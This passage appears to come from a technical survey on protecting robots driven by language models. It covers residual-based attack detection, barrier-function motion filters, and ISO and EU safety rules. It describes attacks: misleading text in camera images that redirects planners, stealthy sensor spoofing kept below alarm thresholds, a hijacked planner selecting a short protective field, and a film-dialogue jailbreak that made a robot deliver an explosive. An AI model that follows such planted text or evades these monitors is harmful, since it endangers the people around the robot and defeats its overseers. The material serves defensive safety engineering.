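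A false sign that stays in place passes all of these checks. Checking again later helps more with claims about events. If a notice says a cleaning crew is blocking the corridor for five minutes, the robot can look again after five minutes. It can also check its record of earlier visits to see whether the notice is new. A new notice is worth verifying, though genuine notices are also new at some point.

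### The residual test

The robot's own motion can refute a false claim about where it is. From its wheel sensors and motor commands, the robot predicts what it should measure next. The difference between the measured value y and the predicted value ŷ is called the residual. Dividing its square by its expected variance S gives a score that takes the normal size of errors into account:

d² = (y − ŷ)² / S

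The robot raises an alarm if d² exceeds a threshold. If ordinary errors follow a bell curve, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, so engineers can choose an acceptable false alarm rate and look up the matching threshold. *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) sets thresholds this way for control systems in general. For a single measurement, a threshold of 6.63 gives a false alarm rate of 1%, and 10.83 gives 0.1%.

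Suppose the hospital robot's predicted position, based on its wheel sensors, is 12.0 metres along a corridor, but a door number indicates that it is at 13.5 metres. The expected variance of the difference is 0.25 square metres, so the typical error is half a metre.

d² = (13.5 − 12.0)² / 0.25 = 2.25 / 0.25 = 9.0

This exceeds 6.63, so the robot raises an alarm. But a 1% false alarm rate is high for a test that runs often. At one test per second, a ten-minute delivery has 600 tests and would produce about six false alarms without any attack. Raising the threshold to 10.83 cuts this to 0.6 per delivery, but the false door number would then pass the test.

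Adding up the scores from several measurements helps with both problems. For the sum of five independent scores, the threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate is 20.52. If five measurements are each 1.5 metres off, their scores add up to 45, well above the threshold. The same delivery now has 120 tests, so about 11% of deliveries would have a false alarm. However, the robot may drive for five seconds before it detects the error. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) describes the same trade-offs, where using more measurements makes detection more sensitive but slower, and raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and sensitivity.

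*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) used a model of a small wheeled robot's motion to check its three sensors. In tests on the physical robot, when at least one sensor gave correct readings, false positives and false negatives each averaged below 1%, and detection took 0.40 seconds on average. The method doesn't rely on a majority vote, so it could identify the correct sensor even when the other two gave false readings. *Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018) presented a "control invariant" approach, which also tests whether a vehicle moves as its controls and physics predict.

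A patient attacker can stay below the threshold of 20.52. If each false measurement is only half a metre off, five of them add up to a score of 5. A robot that corrects its position towards each measurement will then make its next prediction from a slightly wrong place, and the error can grow until the robot mistakes one room for another. *Attack-Resilient Design for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023) states that, for the false data it studies, no monitor can by definition identify a stealthy attack. A smaller variance would limit the attacker to smaller errors, but the robot would need better sensors to justify it.

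The test also misses most hijacked plans, because the residuals stay small when a robot drives normally to the wrong station.

### Genuine temporary signs and stale maps

The simplest way for a robot to settle disagreements is to ignore every sign that isn't on its map. This would stop many attacks, but the robot would also miss warnings about wet paint, a broken lift or a closed road. Burbano and colleagues point to self-driving cars that have struggled with construction workers' hand signals and signs. They argue that authenticating every instruction works only where the group of trusted people is fixed and known. A hospital could nearly meet that condition for its own notices, but it can't be met on a public street.

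In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of blocking all text. They added either helpful or misleading text to images and recorded how often it changed the agent's plan. The table shows results for a GPT-4o agent that edits photographs, where the helpful text was a copyright notice or a request not to change the image.

| Defence | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
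|---|---|---|
| None | 7.78% | 55.87% |
| Separate text-recognition software | 2.00% | 34.00% |
| Removal of all embedded instructions | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 1.11% | 99.00% |

The method uses three model calls where the unprotected agent needs one. The first call lists all text and symbols in the image, the second judges whether they are helpful or misleading given the user's request, and the third makes the plan. Across seven models, on photograph editing and simulated household tasks, attacks using misleading text succeeded in 2.46% of cases on average, and most models followed helpful text more than 95% of the time.

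In individual cases, a robot arm also heeded a handwritten warning about wet paint, and a driving model stopped at a "Road Closed" sign that it had ignored without the defence. In a landing task, the method rejected a false sign because people were visible on the roof.

All of this evidence came from the camera image. The people visible on the roof could show that the sign there was false, but nothing in the driving case tested whether the road was closed, and a well-made false closure notice might have passed. A wrong judgement could also be harmful, because when the second call classifies the text as helpful, the planner drops the user's request and plans from the text alone. It would be safer to let the text only add restrictions to the original task, so that a false sign classified as helpful could stop the robot but couldn't give it a new destination.

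When a sign and a map conflict, a false sign is usually the least likely explanation. Suppose that in 100,000 readings, a hospital robot misreads 500 signs and encounters 100 changes that aren't yet on the map and one false sign. Looking again from another angle corrects nearly all the misreadings. Of the roughly 101 conflicts that remain, 100 are due to an outdated map. Staff who investigate them will soon learn to trust the sign, which would help an attacker.

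How much checking a sign needs should therefore depend more on the consequences of a mistake than on its likelihood. The robot can immediately obey a sign that restricts it, such as one that closes a corridor, because obeying it wrongly usually only causes a delay. A sign that permits something, such as a landing or a higher speed, should need agreement from the map, another sensor or a person. Delays can also do harm, for example if a false closure holds up urgent medicine, so restrictions from unverified signs should be provisional.

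Khalid and Min (2026), in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, designed such a procedure for warehouse robots. In their scenario, a false report of obstacles has already deceived the language model that manages the robots. The software keeps the report out of the trusted map and gives each robot one of three roles:

- Verify: drive to a spot with a clear view of the claimed obstacles and scan them.
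- Adapt: take a temporary detour around the places nobody has checked yet.
- Hold: continue on the original route, because it avoids the claimed obstacles or because another robot should have checked them in time.

Places that no remaining route crosses can be checked later. As soon as any robot scans the site of a reported obstacle and finds open floor, the software removes the block. Each detour can force other robots to change course, so removing the block keeps one false report from rerouting the whole fleet. The tests don't show how the method handles a real blockage or a deceived scanner, because every reported obstacle was false and every scan was correct.

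A single robot can also postpone a decision. *Gamma* (2026) checks claims output by the language models that direct a robot arm, and it can admit, defer, correct or reject each one. If a model outputs the claim that the arm has pressed a button, but the button still looks unpressed in every recent image, *Gamma* defers the claim. The arm then keeps trying to press the button as if the claim had not been made, and the software checks again at the next step. A hospital robot could similarly defer a notice that a corridor is closed and continue towards a point from which its scanner can check the corridor.

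These comparisons are easier if every record includes its source. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) recommends that each claim passed between robots specify its source, evidence, authorisation, scope and age. Otherwise, one robot could read a false sign and report it to a second, which would accept the report because it came from another robot. Liu and colleagues call for similar records for the facts a planner uses, but only 8 of the 61 defences in their survey protect the robot's record of the world.

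The date and source of a map entry matter most when robots help to update the map. *bAdvertisement* suggests a shared database in which drivers report the location and content of signs, which would get maps updated sooner. But if a robot that reads a false room number can change the shared map, the next robot will find that the sign and the map agree. New entries should therefore stay provisional until someone with authority over the building or road confirms them.

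## Filters that correct motion commands

A robot with an accurate map and an authorised plan can still hit someone. The plan sends the hospital robot along a corridor to Station 101, but it doesn't set the robot's speed when a nurse steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead. A motion filter between the motion controller and the motors changes commands that would bring the robot too close to something. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes it as the layer that overrides or adjusts a language model's commands before they reach the motors.

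A motion filter replaces a dangerous command with the nearest safe one, so the robot can often continue its task, whereas other guardrails usually accept or reject an action. *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists several ways to build these filters, including control barrier functions and predictive control.

### How fast the safety margin may shrink

A control barrier function is a formula that turns the robot's current state into a single number, its safety margin. The robot is safe while this number is zero or more. The method is older than robots planned by language models, and *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers its theory and applications. For a single obstacle, the margin h can be:

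h = distance to the obstacle − required gap

A filter that waited for h to reach zero would act too late. Instead, it limits how fast h may shrink, and the limit gets stricter as the robot gets closer:

ḣ ≥ −k × h

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and k is a constant the engineers choose. Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle, the required gap is 0.3 metres and k is 2 per second. The margin is 0.2 metres, so the robot may approach the obstacle at no more than 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres per second.

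| Distance | Margin | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.7 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 0 |

If the robot always approaches at the highest permitted speed, its margin falls from 20 centimetres to 2.7 centimetres after one second and about 4 millimetres after two, but never reaches zero. A robot that starts with a positive margin therefore keeps one, as long as it can carry out every corrected command.

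Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem to choose one:

u_safe = the permitted command u that minimises |u − u_planned|²

For example, if the planned command is 0.8 metres per second towards the obstacle and 0.6 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.4 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot veers to the side. The filter would not change a planned approach at 0.3 metres per second.

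A larger k lets the robot approach faster but requires stronger brakes. In the same position, a k of 5 would allow 1.0 metre per second, but the robot would have to decelerate at 5 metres per second squared to keep within the limit, compared with 0.8 when k is 2. With a smaller k, the robot slows down well before every wall and trolley.

### A filter around a vision-language-action model

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS for a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. It works as follows:

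1. A separate vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints turn it into a cloud of points in space.
3. The software discards stray points and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the rest. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper.
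4. For each motion command, the filter calculates the distance between the ellipsoids and picks the nearest permitted command.

The optimisation takes 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of each control cycle.

The researchers tested AEGIS in simulation on 16 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with an obstacle either near the target or in the arm's path. They ran 1,600 episodes with the model π0.5, first letting it control only the gripper's position, then both its position and rotation. The "long" tasks have several steps, such as putting two items in a basket.

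| Control and tasks | No collision, without filter | No collision, with filter | Task success, without filter | Task success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only, all tasks | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Position only, long tasks | 12.8% | 79.6% | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| Position and rotation, all tasks | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Position and rotation, long tasks | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |

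On average, the filter improved both safety and task success, partly because knocking over an obstacle can leave the robot unable to see its target. But success fell by 8 percentage points on long tasks with rotation. Hu and colleagues observed that corrections can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, where the model may behave erratically.

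Episodes continued after a collision, so some successful episodes included one. With rotation and the filter, the share of episodes that finished the task without a collision could be anywhere from 36.4% to 67.5%. Without the filter, it was at most 17.1%.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the software has chosen the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to the software picking the wrong object, misplacing it or discarding too many of its points. The filter also ignores the rest of the arm, so the elbow can still hit something. The researchers repeated the comparison on a real arm and showed it on video, but they give no success rates for the real-arm runs.

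The first step may be vulnerable to false signs. The model that picks the obstacle sees the same scene as the model controlling the arm, so text in view might lead it to name a harmless object and leave the real obstacle unprotected. The study didn't test this. A filter meant to withstand hijacking would be safer if it treated everything in the workspace as an obstacle except the objects the robot must touch for the operator's task.

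### Looking further ahead

AEGIS checks only the next command, so it may correct the arm sharply at the last moment. It can also cause a deadlock. If the planned command points straight at an obstacle, the nearest permitted commands slow the arm until it stops, which is safe but never gets it around the obstacle.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the condition to ten future actions at once. The π0.5 model produces these actions together by starting from random numbers and refining them in ten rounds. After each round, the software predicts the gripper's path and makes the smallest correction that keeps the whole path clear. The model then continues from the corrected version, so it can adapt the rest of the movement.

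On the same set of tasks, with position control only, this method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed the task in 81.6%. On long tasks, the success rate was 76.8%, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS. The comparison isn't fair because English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS estimated them from camera and depth images. Their AEGIS figures also match those in Hu and colleagues' paper, which suggests English and colleagues didn't rerun it. The gain on long tasks is large enough that looking ahead probably helps, though the study can't show by how much.

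This method also has to run inside the model's process for generating actions. If an attacker might control the planner's output directly, the robot still needs a separate filter after the model.

### Limits that depend on meaning

An ordinary motion filter would let an arm carry a full cup of water over a laptop, because nothing collides. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds limits for such cases. Its software builds a labelled 3D map of the scene, then uses GPT-4o to identify which positions and movements are unsafe for the object in the gripper. If these include holding water above the laptop, the software extends the laptop's shape upwards, beyond the arm's reach. The filter then keeps the gripper out of that space as if it were solid. The limit doesn't apply when the gripper is holding a dry sponge.

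The model can also mark an object as needing caution, which lowers the permitted approach speed. In one demonstration, the cautious setting allowed a quarter of the usual speed at the same margin. For a cup of water, the filter also discourages tilting.

In the tests, a person steered a real robot arm towards both safe and unsafe positions. The table gives the average share of time the arm broke at least one limit, for four of the eight combinations of scene and object.

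| Objects on the table | Object in the gripper | No filter | Collision filter | Filter with meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column show only that the arm kept to the limits GPT-4o had written, which may themselves be wrong. In a separate test with more than 50 known limits, GPT-4o found 99% of them, but only 60% of the limits it produced were correct. Unnecessary limits are less dangerous than missing ones, but they leave the arm less room to work. Brunke and colleagues don't report how often the arm completed its tasks with the filter. In a small user study on carrying bottles, people steering the arm completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter and 120 without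 it, so the limits didn't slow them down.

*CSF* (2026) describes a filter for humanoid robots that generate whole-body movements from text descriptions. The same movement may be harmless when aimed at an object but harmful when aimed at a person, so the filter judges the movement and the scene together, using rules written in ordinary language.

### Turning instructions into motion limits

People on site often know about hazards that no engineer anticipated. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a system that lets them add limits in ordinary language while a wheeled robot is working. In one example, a nurse tells a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed. GPT-4o converts the instruction into a short record of the type of limit, the object, a distance, a top speed and a top turning rate. The robot's cameras then locate the object, and the filter applies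 the limit.

This filter uses predictive control instead of a barrier function prepared in advance. At each step, it simulates 50 possible command sequences over a short period, finds the smallest safety margin in each, and repeats the search around the best sequence. One version runs the planned command if its predicted margin is large enough and otherwise switches to the safest sequence found. A smoother version compares 25 alternative commands and picks the permitted one closest to the plan. The first version takes 2 milliseconds and the smoother one takes 10.

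The team ran each instruction five times in simulation, with a limit of 35 seconds per run. The table compares the new filter with one that prevented only collisions.

| Type of instruction | Obeyed, collision filter | Obeyed, new filter | Timed out, new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an area | 25% | 100% | 10% |
| Don't go beneath something | 80% | 100% | 8% |
| Keep a set distance | 0% | 100% | 20% |
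| Slow down near something | 17% | 93% | 3% |
| Several limits combined | 33% | 93% | 20% |
| Vague warnings, such as "be extra careful near stairs" | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The vague warnings had the highest cost, although that result comes from only ten runs. Runs timed out when the software marked too large an area as forbidden or the filter kept overriding the planned route. GPT-4o translated 52 of 60 instructions correctly and asked for clarification on the other eight instead of guessing.

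In these tests, the route planner also received the new limits and tried to comply with them, so the results don't show how well the filter would restrain a hijacked planner that ignored them. Feng and colleagues also give no formal guarantee, because the filter checks only a short way ahead and its random search can miss a safe sequence of commands.

A robot that accepts such instructions also needs to check who gave them, because a false instruction to stay away from every door could stop deliveries without causing a collision. As with text on signs, instructions are safer if they can add limits but not relax existing ones.

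### Correct positions and the wrong destination

A motion filter works the same way whether a dangerous command comes from a false sign, a malicious operator or an ordinary planning mistake. But every command must pass through it, and the planner must not be able to change the required gap or k.

The filter also depends on correct obstacle positions. In the earlier example, if the map places the obstacle 0.2 metres further away than it is, the filter calculates a margin of 0.4 metres instead of 0.2 and allows 0.8 metres per second, twice the proper limit. The robot would then stop about 0.1 metres from the obstacle instead of 0.3. If the error were more than 0.3 metres, or the map left the obstacle out, the robot could hit it.

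Engineers can widen the required gap to allow for such errors, but this rules out some narrow passages. A robot 0.6 metres wide that must keep 0.3 metres clear on each side needs a passage 1.2 metres wide. With a gap of 0.4 metres, it needs 1.4 metres and can no longer use a doorway 1.3 metres wide.

Even with perfect position data, the filter can't distinguish Station 103 from Station 101, so it may help a hijacked plan succeed by steering the robot safely around obstacles on the way. Taheri and colleagues similarly point out that AEGIS and the filter by Feng and colleagues adjust the current command but don't revise multi-step plans.

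Some newer filters can enforce part of a task. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a filter steered an arm towards the block named in an instruction, though the arm completed the stack much less often than it reached the right block. If the instruction came from a signed mission, a filter like this might stop the arm from picking up the wrong package.

A robot can also use separate checks for its plan and its motion. SAFER, presented in *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025), checks the plan with a second language model and the motion with control barrier functions.

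### When no permitted command exists

If the obstacle isn't moving and the robot can stop instantly, standing still is always permitted, because it keeps the margin constant. But real robots need time to brake, and people move. Suppose a person is 0.5 metres away and walking towards the robot at 1.0 metre per second. With the earlier settings, the margin may shrink by only 0.4 metres per second, so the robot has to back away at at least 0.6 metres per second. If there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the condition.

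*Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) notes that limiting the robot's commands removes the guarantee that the optimisation has a solution. The filter may have no valid command because the robot is already in danger or because the engineers chose the margin badly. Suppose someone pushes a trolley into the robot's path, 0.5 metres ahead. The robot can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared and must stop within 0.2 metres to stay out of the required gap.

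| Speed | Stopping distance | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 0.18 m | Stops with 2 cm of margin left |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.32 m | Stops 12 cm inside the required gap |

At both 0.6 and 0.8 metres per second, the filter permits no command because the robot cannot immediately slow to the required 0.4 metres per second. At 0.6 metres per second, the filter's settings are at fault, since the robot can still stop in time. Raising k to 5 would permit the whole braking manoeuvre. At 0.8 metres per second, no value of k helps because the robot cannot stop before the margin reaches zero.

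*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) recommends checking for such unrecoverable states before adjusting the margin or k. In one of its examples, tuning k made a permitted command available again, but only temporarily. *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (2021) shows how to choose the rate so that a permitted command exists in the robot's present state, but this doesn't ensure that one will exist a moment later.

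A better solution is to subtract the stopping distance from the margin:

h = distance − required gap − speed² / (2 × maximum braking)

In the example, this gives 0.02 metres at the lower speed and −0.12 at the higher one, so the filter can distinguish the two cases. While the new margin is zero or more, the filter always permits full braking in front of a stationary obstacle. The robot would also slow down earlier, so it would enter fewer states that it can't recover from, though it could still end up in one if an obstacle suddenly appeared at close range. Pandya and colleagues define the safe states in general as those from which some sequence of actions avoids failure indefinitely, so no guardrail can prevent failure from any other state.

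A robot may also be able to meet each of its limits separately but not all of them together. For example, it may have to move forward at no more than 0.1 metres per second to avoid a person in front, but at least 0.3 to avoid a trolley approaching from behind. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) warns that testing certain limits one at a time doesn't establish that the robot can meet them all together.

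A common remedy is to let the optimisation break a limit in exchange for a penalty. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that this ensures a solution but no longer guarantees that the solution is safe. Brunke and colleagues used this approach for tilting but kept the collision limits strict, so their filter can let a cup tilt when the optimisation would otherwise have no solution. Putting collisions ahead of spills is sensible when the cup holds water, but would be a poor choice if it held acid.

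Feng and colleagues' smoother filter switches to the safest sequence it has found when no nearby command is permitted. If even that sequence has a negative margin, the robot may be in an unrecoverable state, or the search may have missed a safe sequence. Each search starts from the previous solution to make such misses less likely. If the search still finds nothing safe, the robot should usually brake as hard as it can without falling or dropping its load, and certified limits on speed and force must then prevent serious injury from any impact.

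## Industrial safety standards as limits independent of the planner

When a motion filter has no safe command left, the remaining protection is a safety-rated function that slows the robot or cuts power to its motors. Factories used such functions long before robots were connected to language models. A hijacked planner has little influence over them because they run on separate certified hardware, read their own sensors and take no instructions from the language model. But they protect people mainly from the robot's movement, so a hijacked plan can do a lot of harm without triggering them.

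### From the scanner to the motors

Suppose a false sign leads the planner to drive a factory robot towards a worker. A typical protective chain works like this:

1. A laser scanner sweeps a beam around the robot and measures the distance to whatever reflects it.
2. If something enters the protective field, an area that engineers have set in advance, the scanner switches off two output signals. Both signals are on while the field is clear, so a cut cable also stops the robot.
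3. A safety controller reads the signals on two processors. It orders a stop if either signal goes off or if the processors disagree.
4. The motor drives brake the robot while the controller checks that it is slowing down. If it isn't, the controller cuts the power to the motors immediately.
5. The controller keeps the robot stopped until the field is clear and the robot meets the conditions for a restart.

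The planner can output any command, but the motors can carry it out only while the safety controller keeps their power enabled. Words on a sign can't affect whether the controller does this, because it relies on a scanner that measures distances and doesn't read text.

The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that stop controls take priority over start controls and that nothing prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command. A person normally has to restart the machine, but in automatic mode it may restart by itself if this creates no danger. A hijacked robot could therefore stop for a worker, wait until the worker has left, and then continue with the attacker's plan.

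The safety chain is independent of the planner only if the planner can't change its settings. Many mobile robots have a long protective field for high speeds and a short one for low speeds. If the planner's software chooses the field, a hijacked planner could select the short one and then drive fast. A safety-rated measurement of wheel speed should determine the field instead. Engineers can also mute a protective device, which briefly suspends it, for example to let a pallet through. The planner must not be able to trigger muting.

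None of this prevents an attacker from stopping the robot. Anyone can do that by leaving a box in the protective field.

### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades a safety function by how often it is likely to fail dangerously, meaning it does not work when someone needs it. The five performance levels run from a to e. Level a requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, level d fewer than one per million hours, and level e fewer than one per ten million. Engineers choose the level based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are in danger, and whether they could get out of the way.

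If a robot runs for 4,000 hours a year, its level d stop function would fail dangerously less than once in 250 years on average. A fleet of 1,000 such robots could have up to four of these failures a year, but each would injure someone only if a person needed the stop function before the fault was detected.

These rates cover faults such as a worn relay or a failed chip, but not a protective field that an attacker shrank or an engineer made too small. They also can't be compared with an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed rather than a rate per hour.

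### What ISO 10218 certifies

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued new editions of both in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot alone, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application, which includes the robot, its gripper, the objects it handles, its program and the equipment around it.

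The new Part 2 (ISO, 2025) includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a space with people. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, clarifies the requirements for safety functions, and sets performance requirements for these functions in a mandatory annex.

Part 2 doesn't use the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can validate only a complete application as collaborative. This is difficult with a language-model planner, because the program and the objects are part of the application, and the planner may write a new program or choose a different object every few minutes. Validating an arm for moving cardboard boxes doesn't cover picking up a box cutter from the same table. A fixed list of skills and objects would also help with validation, since it gives engineers a limited set of tasks to assess.

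### Monitored standstill and separation

The simplest way for a person and a robot to share a space is for the robot to stand still while the person is there. During a monitored standstill, the motors keep their power and a safety function checks that no joint moves. If a hijacked planner commands a movement, the function cuts the power as soon as the arm starts to move. The robot does no work while a person is present, so this method suits jobs where people enter only occasionally, such as to load parts.

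Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep moving as long as it could stop before a person reached it. The required distance is:

S = vₕ × (Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣ × Tᵣ + B + C + Z

The next table explains each term and works through an example.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| vₕ × (Tᵣ + Tₛ) | How far the person walks while the system reacts (Tᵣ) and the robot stops (Tₛ) | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
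| vᵣ × Tᵣ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| B | How far the robot moves while braking | | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the field before the sensor detects it | | 0.20 m |
| Z | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | | 0.10 m |
| S | Required distance | | 1.19 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement. The standards assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second when the system doesn't measure the person's speed. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the same 0.4 seconds and reach the robot before it stopped.

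The stopping time and braking distance also depend on the robot's load. Suppose the planner has the robot lift something heavier than the engineers allowed for, and the robot now takes 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres to stop. The required distance rises to 1.61 metres, but the safety controller still uses 1.19 metres unless a safety-rated function detects the extra weight. A hijacked planner could cause this without changing any safety setting. The engineers therefore have to set the distance for the heaviest object the robot can lift, or give the robot a reliable way to refuse objects heavier than they allowed for.

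A slower robot needs less room. If the robot in the example brakes equally hard at every speed, the distances are:

| Robot speed | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 2.22 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.19 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.79 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.61 m |

The robot can therefore slow down as a person approaches and stop only if the person gets very close. How much this slows the work depends on how often people are nearby, so a figure from one site may not apply to another. For example, a 100-metre trip at 1.0 metre per second takes 100 seconds. If the robot slows to 0.5 metres per second to pass people along 30 metres of the route, the trip takes 130 seconds. If a narrow corridor forces it to slow to 0.25 metres per second there, the trip takes 190 seconds, nearly twice the original time. Better sensors help because they reduce the reaction time and the measurement error, which shortens the distance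 the robot must keep from people.

### Limits on force

Some jobs require a person and a robot to work within reach of each other. Power and force limiting allows contact between them but keeps it too gentle to cause injury. The arm detects contact from the forces on its joints or the current in its motors, and stops when the force exceeds a limit. Engineers also make the arm light and pad its edges.

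ISO/TS 15066 set separate force limits for a robot that traps part of the body and one that strikes it briefly. The limit for trapping the chest was 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and a brief blow was allowed twice that force. The limit for trapping the face was 65 newtons. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 puts the contact limits in an informative annex, which offers guidance, while its annex on separation distance is mandatory.

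To convert a force limit into a speed limit, engineers can treat the collision as a moving mass that hits a spring. The highest permitted speed is:

v = F / √(k × μ)

Here F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. The remaining term, μ, combines the mass of that part of the body with the moving mass of the robot:

μ = 1 / (1/m_person + 1/m_robot)

Suppose the robot's moving mass is 10 kilograms, the person's is 40 kilograms, and the chest compresses 1 millimetre for every 25 newtons, so k is 25,000 newtons per metre. Then μ is 8 kilograms, and a force limit of 280 newtons allows a speed of 0.63 metres per second. If the robot's moving mass is 20 kilograms, the allowed speed falls to 0.48 metres per second. An arm that normally moves at 1.0 metre per second would have to slow by 37 percent in the first case and 52 percent in the second, but only where it might hit someone.

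### Harm within the limits

A limit on force protects people much less if the robot is holding something sharp. A force of 100 newtons on a pad with an area of 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. The same force on a knife edge with a contact area of 0.01 square centimetres produces 10,000 newtons per square centimetre. An integrator who knows the robot will use a knife can add a guard or keep people away. But if a hijacked planner makes the robot pick up a knife during a task that doesn't need one, the safety controller usually has no sensor that could detect the knife.

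Limits on speed and force also may not prevent burns from hot liquids. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, a robotics researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, says that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The arm can make the same slow movement in both cases and stay within those limits. In the same article, Alexander Robey, who also worked on RoboGuard, argues that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks, but that robots controlled by AI need several layers of protection.

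ISO 10218-2 only partly covers hazards from the loads a robot handles. Its introduction gives a hot metal bolt as an example of a small but harmful load, but its scope excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids. Someone still has to assess the risk from these loads, and following this standard is not enough to address it.

Safety-rated functions, like other safety checks, allow off-task actions such as driving to the wrong station or recording in a private office. Penn Engineering describes an experiment in which researchers presented their instructions as film dialogue and got a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device. A robot could make such a delivery while keeping its distance from everyone on the way.

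Homes raise a further difficulty because they have no fixed zone that people stay out of. In a kitchen 2.4 metres wide, a robot that needs 1.19 metres of clearance would have to slow down or stop almost every time someone came in, and it could never hand anyone a cup at full speed. Limits on force would let it work closer to people, but they would not prevent scalds if it spilled hot coffee. ISO 10218 also assumes that the people near the robot are working adults, whereas a home may contain small children.

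### Robots that ISO 10218 doesn't cover

ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover the hospital delivery robot because it excludes healthcare, service robots in places open to the public, and the movement of mobile platforms. For a robot that only carries packages, the relevant standard is probably ISO 13482, which covers service robots. The 2014 edition was still in force in June 2026. ISO had registered a new edition for formal approval in July 2025 but still listed it as a final draft. The draft covers personal and commercial robots and sets requirements for physical contact with people, but it isn't meant for medical applications.

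Walking robots have had no suitable standard. In a proposal for one, BSI, the British standards body, said that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial sites, and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that have to balance. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a home or a hospital corridor.

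The draft applies to robots that could become unstable without power. A humanoid may then fall, so its safety function has to keep the legs working until the robot reaches a stable position. This makes the trusted part much more complicated than a switch that cuts the power.

ISO has only a working draft for wheeled robots in industry, and it excludes industrial trucks and balancing robots. The United States already has a standard, R15.08. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a 2026 reaffirmation of the part on the robot itself and a new 2026 part on users' responsibilities.

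### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but the EU machinery regulation is binding. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. It also covers machines outside factories, though it excludes many household appliances that come under other EU laws.

Several of the European Union's requirements bear on hijacked planners:

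- Control systems must, where appropriate to the risks, withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings of safety functions in a way that could be dangerous, including while the machine is learning.
- Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against corruption, and the machine must keep evidence of any intervention in its software.
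- Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy must not act beyond their defined task and movement space.

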